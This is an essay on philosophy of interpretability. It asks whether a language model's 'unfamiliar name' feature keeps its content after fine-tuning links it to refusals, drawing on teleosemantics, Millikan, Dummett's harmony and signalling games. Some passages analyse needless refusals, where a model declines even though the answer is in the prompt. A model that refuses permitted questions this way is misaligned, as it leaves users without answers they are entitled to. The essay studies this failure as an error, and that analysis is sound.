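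It isn't obvious how much of training counts as recent. Developers often train a model first on sample conversations and then on comparisons between answers, and may then train it further for safety or reasoning. A feature could gain a function in one stage and lose it in the next. A sensible rule would be to count as recent the training that explains why the feature and its connections are still there, but applying this rule requires knowing whether later training helped preserve them.

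### Selected or merely left in place

Suppose that post-training never alters the weights that determine when the name feature fires. It may still select a new connection because of when the feature fires. Let $a_i$ be the feature's activation on question $i$, and let a part of the model that promotes refusals read it with weight $w$. With a learning rate $\eta$, a step of training changes the weight by

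$$\Delta w = -\eta \sum_i a_i \delta_i$$

Here $\delta_i$ is the change in the loss caused by a small increase in that part's input. For simplicity, let it be −1 when declining is better and +1 when answering is better, and let each activation be 1 or 0. Using the same invented figures as before, the feature fires on 90 of 100 unknown names and 5 of 100 known ones, so the weight rises by $90\eta - 5\eta = 85\eta$. If the feature fired on 50 of each, the increases and decreases would cancel and the connection wouldn't form.

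In this sense, post-training can recruit an unaltered feature because the feature carries information about unknown names. That may be enough for Papineau, since selection has given the new consumer's response a purpose, but not for Neander, whose theory requires selection to have favoured the lower layers' response to unfamiliar names. On her theory, the lower layers' function would still come from pretraining.

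To find out whether post-training also selected the trigger, it isn't enough to check whether the weights behind it changed. Consider two possible ways in which the loss could depend on one of these weights, $v$:

$$L_1(v) = 2, \qquad L_2(v) = 2 + (v-1)^2$$

At $v = 1$ both losses have zero gradient, so neither would change the weight. But if something moves the weight to 1.5, the gradient of $L_1$ is still 0, while the gradient of $L_2$ is 1, so training on $L_2$ moves the weight back toward 1. Training on $L_1$ therefore only leaves the feature in place, while training on $L_2$ maintains it, much as natural selection maintains a trait by removing harmful mutations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how such maintenance can count as selection even after a trait has spread through a whole population.

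A researcher could test this by changing what triggers the feature, perhaps so that it no longer fires on unfamiliar song titles, and then resuming post-training. If the old trigger returned, training was maintaining it. She would need a comparison run without questions about unfamiliar names, because other parts of the training might also restore the trigger.

Removing the feature would provide quicker evidence, provided she measured the right thing. Ferrando and colleagues showed that removing its direction reduced refusals. Whether post-training selected the feature depends on whether removing it makes the model worse by the standard that training used. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, developers typically maximise an objective like this:

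$$J = \mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\, \text{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

The first term is the average reward for the model's answers. The second is a penalty, with strength $\beta$, for moving the model's output probabilities, $\pi$, away from those of an earlier version, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. If removing the feature lowers the reward, the feature contributes to what human raters prefer. If removing it only increases the penalty, post-training may be preserving the feature for its old use. Either result could lower $J$, so she should measure the two terms separately.

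Even a clear fall shows only that the feature helps the finished model. To show that this is why the feature survived, she would also need gradients recorded during post-training, or copies of the model saved along the way. If the feature became useful only in the last hundred steps, its usefulness wouldn't explain how it survived the thousands of steps before them.

### Preference tuning and the world

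Coelho Mollo and Millière use selection to argue that a model trained only on text can represent things outside text. In their account, an internal state represents something in the world only if it carries information about that thing and was selected for carrying it. Next-token prediction has a standard of success within language, which is whether the model predicts the right token. Preference tuning, in which people compare a model's answers, can add a standard that depends on the world, such as whether an answer is true.

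If they are right, post-training could change the name feature's success condition even when suppressing recall and declining to answer seem to share one. Suppose that most web pages give the wrong birthplace for a famous player. Recalling that birthplace helps the base model predict those pages, so the feature should stay inactive. In the chat model, recalling it leads to a false answer, so declining would be better. The model has something useful to recall only if usefulness is judged by prediction rather than truth. This difference matters only for names that the training text is misleading about, which may be why it is easy to overlook.

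The size of this shift depends on how much pretraining had already achieved. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue, more tentatively, that predicting text can sometimes select for states that track the world, as when a model learns board positions to predict legal moves. Biographical facts are less constrained than board games, so the argument is weaker for Wilson Brown.

*Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (Grindrod 2024) objects that fine-tuning is too marginal to make the difference between having content and having none, since it isn't what makes language models impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that impressive outputs and meaningful states are separate matters, and that simple organisms can have meaningful states without impressive outputs. The objection is less troubling here, because even someone who thinks the base model's features already had content can accept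 that a small amount of further training changed it.

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* poses a more direct challenge, arguing that features in pretrained models represent patterns of co-occurrence in text and that fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs. If the raters also believe the wrong birthplace, they will reward it. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) describe an invented system with the same ambiguity, a bank's network that learns to score loan applicants by matching the scores human assessors once gave. The bank says the network's output represents creditworthiness, but training rewarded agreement with the assessors.

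Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that people also depend on one another for most of what they know. Few of us have had any contact with enriched uranium, yet our thoughts are about uranium and not about what experts believe. This is a good reply to the worry that the model's links to the world are indirect, but it doesn't show that training selected for truth where truth and the raters' beliefs differ. Raters who check birthplaces against official records would have beliefs closer to the truth, so what training selected for may vary from one post-training dataset to another.

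*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) objects more broadly that nothing guarantees the model stays connected to the world, since people can freely alter the training data and the ratings. But a theory based on selection doesn't require a guarantee. Actual dogs' hearts have their function even though breeders could have selected for weak hearts. On such a theory, the model's connection to the world depends on whether the ratings developers actually used rewarded accuracy.

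In a 2026 post on the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière write that states which help a model produce true answers persist through fine-tuning because of the information they carry. This is hard to show for a feature that fine-tuning never altered, since under the flat loss $L_1$ the feature would have persisted whether or not it carried useful information. The claim is easier to defend for the feature's connection to refusals, which would not have formed without that information.

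### Two identical models

If training history matters, studying the finished model can't settle what its features represent. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a model that is only pretrained but, by coincidence, ends up with the same weights as a fully trained chat model. On their view, the pretrained model lacks any content that the chat model's states get from preference tuning. The name feature would have the same trigger and lead to the same refusals in both models, and no steering experiment could tell them apart.

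*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) takes a different approach, because interpretability researchers usually want to explain how well a model does what people now use it for. It proposes that a system's function is whatever people design, deploy or use it to do, and that a component's function is its contribution to that, whether or not anyone knows about the component. For example, the Romans wanted concrete that would last in seawater. Certain minerals in it formed microscopic plates that resist fractures, and forming those plates was the minerals' function even though the Romans had no idea this happened.

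On this account, the two identical models have features with the same content if people use both to answer factual questions. The name feature contributes by distinguishing names the model has no information about from names it can answer questions about. If the base model's users want accurate continuations of factual text, the feature may make the same contribution in the base model, and fine-tuning would then not change its content.

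A drawback of this account is that content can change without any training. A novelist might use the same chat model to invent biographies for imaginary players. Declining to answer a question about Wilson Brown would then be a failure, and the feature behind the refusal might contribute nothing useful. The account also relies on people's intentions, which already have content, so it can't explain how content first arises. This reliance may not bother someone trying to predict a model's failures, since what counts as a failure also depends on what its users want.

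## Accounts that use both, and what they count as error

In 1973 the philosopher Michael Dummett distinguished two aspects of a word's use, the grounds for applying it and the consequences of applying it. A feature's trigger corresponds fairly closely to the grounds, and its readout to the consequences. *Not so stable* states Dummett's two aspects as principles about what warrants an assertion containing the word and what follows from that assertion. Dummett demanded that the grounds and consequences be in harmony, so that a speaker can't draw consequences that the grounds don't support.

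His example was "Boche", an old term of abuse for Germans. The ground for calling someone a Boche is that he is German, and the consequence is that he is barbarous and more prone to cruelty than other Europeans. Anyone who uses the word moves from nationality to cruelty without evidence. Arthur Prior had invented a purer case in 1960, the connective "tonk". Like "or", it lets anyone who has established A assert "A tonk B", and like "and", it lets them conclude B from that assertion. Given that LeBron James plays basketball, one can assert that he plays basketball tonk he plays the flute, and conclude that he plays the flute.

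Fine-tuning could create a similar mismatch by changing a feature's readout without changing its trigger. In the earlier example of a model rewarded for refusing to discuss private people, the model treats an obscure professional player as a private person because it doesn't recognise the name, which is as unjustified as calling someone cruel because they are German. Refusing in order to avoid inventing answers fits the old trigger better, because a model that doesn't recognise a name usually has no facts about the person.

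But even those refusals depend on more than the name. Declining makes sense only if the question requires a fact about the person and the prompt doesn't supply it. Rumfitt (2016), in *Against Harmony*, finds a related difficulty with "or". One precise version of the harmony requirement lets us draw a conclusion from "A or B" only if it follows from A alone and from B alone, but ordinary logic lets us use other premises too. If harmony excludes extra premises, hardly any useful response to the name feature is in harmony with its trigger. If harmony allows them, even "Boche" could meet the requirement, given the premise that Germans are cruel. "Boche" is objectionable because that premise is false, so a researcher should ask whether the premises behind the later layers' response are true of the questions the model receives.

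Whether a mismatch changes the feature's content or is a defect in its use depends on whether the content is determined by the feature's trigger, its consequences, or both. Rumfitt credits the logician Gerhard Gentzen with the idea that the rules for introducing a connective define it, and that the rules for drawing conclusions from it must be faithful to that definition. On this view, a stable trigger fixes the feature's content, and a readout that goes beyond that content is a misuse. If the consequences determine the content, the refusals define it and the old trigger now produces misfires. If both do, a new readout changes the content, and the new content may be defective. A researcher can use harmony to notice a mismatch, but not to decide whether to correct the trigger or the readout.

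Rumfitt goes further and denies that a connective needs harmony to have a meaning. He also points out that grounds can come from testimony. According to reliable ancient sources, the pharaoh Cheops was either the son or the stepson of his predecessor, which gives us grounds for the "or" statement but not for either half. A list of a feature's top activating inputs can also leave out some of its grounds, so an apparent mismatch may come from the list. As Timothy Williamson has argued, people who would never use "Boche" still understand it. A feature with mismatched trigger and readout may well have content, though we should expect it to cause errors.

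### Describing and directing

Another way to use both aspects is to give the feature two kinds of content. Millikan's *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (1995) starts from Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a grocery list that can serve as a shopping list or an inventory. A shopping list is directive because it represents what to do, so if it doesn't match what is in the bag, the shopper has made a mistake. An inventory is descriptive because it represents what is the case, so if it doesn't match, the list is wrong.

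Millikan argues that some representations both describe and direct, and she calls them pushmi-pullyu representations, after Doctor Dolittle's two-headed animal. For example, a hen calls her chicks when she finds food. The call's function is to bring them to the food, so it directs them to come and eat. It can perform that function only if there is food, so it also describes food as being there.

This makes it clear what it means to say that the name feature has both descriptive and directive content. If suppressing recall and declining to answer succeed under the same condition, the feature's descriptive content, that the model has no facts about this name, is the same before and after fine-tuning. Its directive content has changed from "don't look this up" to "don't look this up, and decline to answer".

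On Millikan's account, the hen's call leads the chicks straight to action. They don't first come to believe that there is food, then recall that they want to eat, and then work out what to do, so the call isn't a description with an instruction attached. Purely descriptive representations require a more sophisticated system that can combine them with goals. Whether the name feature is two-sided in Millikan's sense therefore depends on what happens between its firing and the refusal. If later layers combine it with information about the question, the prompt and the assistant's instructions, it is closer to a plain description.

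An intermediate stage alone doesn't settle this. If a bee marks the location of nectar on an inner map, Millikan still counts the mark as two-sided as long as the bee uses it only to fly there. The name feature may have at least two uses in the chat model, which would make it less like the bee's mark.

A more serious objection is that the conditions for directive content are too easy to meet. Artiga argues in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that, on the standard version of Millikan's theory, every representation would have both descriptive and directive content. A state counts as a representation only if some consumer has the function of producing an effect in response to it, and directive content requires nothing more than that effect. In one of his examples, a salamander has an internal state that responds to the smell of snakes and makes it forage less. The state would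 describe a predator and also direct the salamander to forage less. By the same reasoning, a feature for DNA sequences would direct later layers to do whatever they are supposed to do with it. Saying that the name feature's directive content has changed would then only mean that its readout acquired a new function.

The philosopher Ward (2026), not the Ward of the backtracking experiments, proposes a stricter standard for directive representations. They help explain how a system reaches a particular outcome when conditions vary. To count as one, a state must make a specific contribution to the outcome that isn't tied to any one behaviour. Ward concludes that researchers should attribute directive content much more sparingly.

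By this standard, stock refusal phrases after steering would not be enough. A researcher could give the chat model a search tool and check whether strengthening the feature now makes it search, which is another way to avoid inventing facts. But the model might also search if the feature only described the name as unknown and later layers used that description sensibly. The researcher could then ask for a fictional biography of Wilson Brown, where invention is the goal. Strengthening the feature should interfere with this task if the feature directs the model to avoid inventing facts, but need not if it only marks the name as unknown.

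### Senders and receivers

Signalling games, which David Lewis introduced in 1969, show how a signal could acquire both kinds of content without anyone intending it. In the simplest one, a sender observes one of two equally likely states and sends one of two signals. A receiver, who sees only the signal, chooses between two acts. Each state has one right act, and both players score 1 if the receiver chooses it and 0 otherwise.

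The players can learn to coordinate even if nobody decides in advance what the signals mean. *Marking Indicatives and Imperatives* (Chen, 2025) describes an urn model of this learning. The sender has an urn for each state, containing balls that stand for signals, and the receiver has one for each signal, containing balls that stand for acts. Each player chooses by drawing a ball. After a success, each returns the ball and adds another of the same kind, which makes that choice more likely next time. Brian Skyrms studied how simple evolutionary processes can lead to the same kind of coordination. Training a language model is roughly comparable. The lower layers act as the sender and the later layers as the receiver, and training reinforces combinations that reduce the loss.

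Once the players coordinate perfectly, each signal corresponds to one state and one act. Simon Huttegger therefore says in *Evolutionary Explanations of Indicatives and Imperatives* that each signal refers to a pair of a state and an act. *On assertoric and directive signals and the evolution of dynamic meaning* describes these meanings as hybrids between assertions and directives, and notes that Lewis had already recognized this. If fine-tuning changes only the readout, it replaces the act in the pair and leaves the state unchanged.

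Lewis proposed separating the two kinds of content by who has to deliberate. Huttegger built this into a game, counting any processing of information that leads to an output as deliberation. A signal is indicative if the receiver has to work out what to do, and imperative if the sender has already done so and the receiver just acts. Vervet monkeys that hear the snake call stand up and look around before deciding how to respond, but they usually run straight up a tree when they hear the leopard call. The name feature would be more like the leopard call if the chat model declined whenever the feature fired strongly, whatever the question, and more like the snake call if later layers first checked whether the prompt contained the answer. Huttegger treats the distinction as a matter of degree, which suits a network whose connections can depend more or less on other features.

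Chen reports Kevin Zollman's objection that signals in Huttegger's game still carry perfect information about both the state and the act. In Zollman's view, an indicative signal should not settle which act is performed. He designed a game with two receivers who must perform different acts. In some solutions, the sender gives both receivers the same signal, which identifies the state, and each receiver responds with its own act. Zollman counts these signals as indicative because one can't tell from the signal alone which act a receiver will perform.

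A feature in the residual stream resembles a signal sent to several receivers, since every later layer can read it. Suppose the chat model's attention heads respond to the name feature by looking up fewer facts, while another component responds by promoting a refusal. By Zollman's test, the feature would then look more like a description than it did when it had a single consumer. So a label such as "declining to answer" could be less appropriate in the chat model, where researchers are most tempted to use it.

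In Chen's own game, each signal has two parts. One carries information about the state, and the other marks whether that information is enough to determine the act or the receiver must also consult something only it can see. The same content can then appear with an imperative or an indicative marker. A chat model might work similarly if the formatting tokens around a user's question made later layers treat the name feature as a cue to decline. The feature would keep its content, and the formatting would determine how the model acts on it.

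In Chen's simulations, however, only about a third of the optimal solutions players found were this tidy. In the others, at least one part of the signal has no constant meaning, because the state it goes with depends on the other part. A researcher could look for the same thing in Gemma by comparing what triggers the feature with and without chat formatting. If the feature fired on unfamiliar names in plain text and on something else in conversations, it would have no single descriptive content to carry from one to the other.

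### The example in bits

Skyrms also measured how much information a signal carries about states and about acts. For a condition $S$ and a firing $F$, the measure compares the probability of $S$ after the firing with its probability before:

$$I(S;F) = \log_2 \frac{P(S \mid F)}{P(S)}$$

The unit is the bit, and each doubling of the probability adds one bit. In the earlier invented example, a firing raises the probability of an unknown name from 10 to 67 percent. Suppose this holds for both models on the same texts, and that the base model declines 2 percent of the time whether or not the feature fires, while the chat model declines 20 percent of the time overall and 80 percent when the feature fires.

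| Condition | Probability overall | Probability given a firing | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| The name is unknown, either model | 10% | 67% | 2.7 bits |
| The base model declines | 2% | 2% | 0 bits |
| The chat model declines | 20% | 80% | 2 bits |

Fine-tuning has left the 2.7 bits of information about names unchanged and added 2 bits about the response. Quite different contents are compatible with these numbers, so they don't show that the 2.7 bits are the feature's descriptive content and the 2 bits its directive content.

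A firing can carry just as many bits about rare strings. The score also depends on how common the condition is. When half the names are unknown, a firing that raises the probability of an unknown name to 95 percent carries only 0.9 bits, but nobody would conclude that the feature now represents unknown names less.

Skyrms's measure of the total quantity of information in a signal averages over all the possibilities, including those that the signal makes less likely. For known and unknown names, this gives

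$$0.67 \times 2.7 - 0.33 \times 1.4 \approx 1.3 \text{ bits}$$

and for the chat model's response it gives $0.8 \times 2 - 0.2 \times 2 = 1.2$ bits. The two kinds of information now look almost equal, although neither the feature nor the model has changed.

The 2 bits about declining also don't show that the model uses the feature to decline. A different feature might recognise unfamiliar names and cause all the refusals. Removing the name feature would then have no effect, but its firings would still predict refusals just as well. Conversely, the feature could have an important effect on which facts the base model looks up, despite the 0 bits there. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) makes the general point that a system can share a lot of information with something in its environment without having any state that represents it. For a state to represent something,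 the paper requires later operations to be sensitive to what the state is about.

Information also doesn't determine what counts as an error. *Use and usability* compares someone who sees normally with someone wearing glasses that flip the image. The second person reaches to the left for an object on the right, yet both people's visual states carry the same amount of information about where things are. Similarly, if the chat model answers a question even though the feature fired, we can't tell from the 80 percent figure whether the feature gave a false warning or the later layers failed to use a correct one.

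### Combining information with use

Information and use play different roles in Nicholas Shea's theory. *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) defines a system's task functions as outcomes that it brings about robustly and that some process has stabilised. Landau and Keren explain that this process can be evolution, learning or design. An internal state represents a condition if its correlation with that condition explains how the system achieves those outcomes. The correlation must exist before the system can exploit it, and the task determines which of the state's many correlations matter.

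Suppose post-training has made avoiding invented facts one of the chat model's task functions. The name feature helps because its firing correlates with missing facts. If the same correlation explains how the feature helped the base model predict text, the feature's content stays the same although its readout has changed. If the refusals instead succeed by protecting private people, a different correlation explains the success, and the content changes. Papineau's success conditions led to similar conclusions, but Shea also requires the feature to carry information about the condition. If the feature fired no more often on private people than on anyone else, the refusals might occasionally succeed, but the feature wouldn't represent privacy.

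Shea's theory does not settle a feature's content when two correlations explain the success equally well, as "rare string" and "no facts to recall" may do for correctly spelled names. It also does not settle the content of a response that has no history. Donald Davidson imagined lightning in a swamp accidentally creating a molecule-for-molecule copy of a person. According to Landau and Keren, Shea accepts that such a copy would have no settled content at first, though it could acquire some by interacting with its environment and learning from feedback. Similarly, if a corrupted file accidentally gave the base model a new connection from the name feature to declining, that connection would have no task function yet. The feature could still keep whatever content it had from helping to predict text.

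Harding's criteria of information, use and possible misrepresentation apply to one task at a time. In the base model, the feature's information about unknown names might help the model predict text but not decide when to decline. The feature would then represent unknown names in the first task but not in the second. In the chat model, it could represent them in both. On this view, fine-tuning adds to the tasks in which the feature represents something, and what it represents can stay the same.

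That helps describe the change, but it makes claims about features less general. *Representation in large language models* raises this as a drawback of including the task in the criteria. A researcher who explains suppressed recall by saying that the feature represents unknown names can't use that claim to explain a refusal until she has tested it for that task. Harding's criteria also don't distinguish between properties that always occur together in the task, since the model may use information about one by using information about the other. And they can't determine what a feature represents when nobody has specified a task, as usually happens when researchers label the latents of a dictionary.

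Chalmers discusses the roles of information and use in theories of content. Information seems to work well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as addition or democracy. Use works better for those concepts, although it often leaves several interpretations open. His own theory gives the central role to something like information in perception and to inferential role in cognition.

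By analogy, one might rely mostly on triggers for features close to a model's input and on readouts for those close to its output. "Unfamiliar name" would then suit an early feature and "I cannot answer" a late one. But the name feature is in the middle layers, and Chalmers doesn't offer a rule for cases where information and use point to different contents. Such cases arise even without fine-tuning. He notes that a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet can also fire on other bridges, whereas amplifying it makes the model talk about the Golden Gate Bridge. Someone relying on triggers might say the latent represents a broader class of bridges, while someone relying on steering would probably count the other bridges as misfires.

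Chalmers's proposed log of a model's thoughts would list judgments and goals separately, which suggests that the two contents might belong to different states. For Wilson Brown, the base model's log might contain the judgment that it has no facts about the name, and the chat model's log might add the goal of declining. That goal could depend on another feature or a combination of several. In that case, the name feature would have kept its old content, and the chat model would have gained a goal triggered by it. Chalmers cautions that it is not yet obvious whether sparse autoencoders capture attitudes such as goals.

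### Which firings are mistakes

The choice between these contents matters most where they disagree about errors. Suppose a user asks the chat model where someone was born, and the name feature fires in each of these cases:

| Firing | "Unfamiliar name" | "I recall no facts about this" | "I cannot answer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invented name, such as Wilson Brown | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| An obscure person whose birthplace the model knows | Depends on what "unfamiliar" means | Mistaken | Mistaken |
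| An unfamiliar name, with the birthplace in the prompt | Correct | Correct | Mistaken |

Researchers can't tell which of the three contents a label means by testing it only on invented names. Firing on the obscure person's name is probably a mistake if "unfamiliar" means the model doesn't recognise the name, but correct if it means the name was rare in the training text.

When the prompt supplies the birthplace, the model can answer without recalling anything, so "I cannot answer" is false even though the model's memory contains nothing about the person. The order in which Gemma processes text is another reason to doubt that the feature has this content. Gemma reads from left to right, so the activations at a name can depend only on that name and what precedes it. If the birthplace comes later in the prompt, the lower layers cannot use it when they activate the feature. The question may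 also come later, and it might only ask how many letters are in the name.

A researcher could therefore compare prompts that give the birthplace before the name with prompts that give it after. If the feature fires equally strongly in both, its trigger does not depend on whether the model can answer. Neander would take this as evidence that the feature's content is not "I cannot answer", while someone who determines content by the feature's use could still call the firings mistakes. If the feature stops firing when the birthplace comes first, its trigger is broader than the lists of known and unknown names suggested, and the researcher should check whether this was already true in the base model.

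The two-sided account handles the last case differently. If the model declines although the birthplace is in the prompt, the descriptive part of the firing is correct, because the model had no facts of its own. The directive part can't be false, because it is an instruction, and the model carried it out. The error is that declining didn't serve its purpose. "I cannot answer" and "decline" are therefore different contents, although a researcher who looks only at refusals might use them as labels for the same thing.

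How much the choice matters depends on the questions users ask. In a quiz app, 100 firings might include 85 on invented names, 10 on obscure people the model knows about and 5 on unfamiliar names with the details in the prompt. If the content is "I recall no facts about this", 10 firings are mistakes. If it is "I cannot answer", 15 are. In an app that answers questions about documents, the same three groups might account for 20, 10 and 70 firings. The first content would still give 10 mistakes, but the second would give 80. Someone who tested both labels only in the quiz app would have little reason to prefer either, even though the second fails badly in the document app.

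Someone who carries the label "unfamiliar name" from the base model to the chat model will look for the cause of a needless refusal in the later layers, which received an accurate signal about the name but didn't account for the prompt. Someone who relabels the feature "I cannot answer" will think the feature misfired and may try to suppress it. The attention heads that look up facts might then attend more to the name, and the model could invent details that aren't in the document.

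Recording the trigger and the readout separately for each model is safer. For Gemma's base version, the entry might be "fires on names about which the model recalls nothing; may reduce attention to them". For the chat version, a researcher could copy the first half only after testing the feature on obscure people the model can recall facts about and on names whose details are in the prompt. She would add "promotes declining when strengthened" as a finding about the chat model, with the steering strength and the prompts she used. A monitor for detecting missing knowledge could then use the first half of the entry. A monitor for predicting refusals would need the second half and evidence about what else in the prompt makes the model decline.
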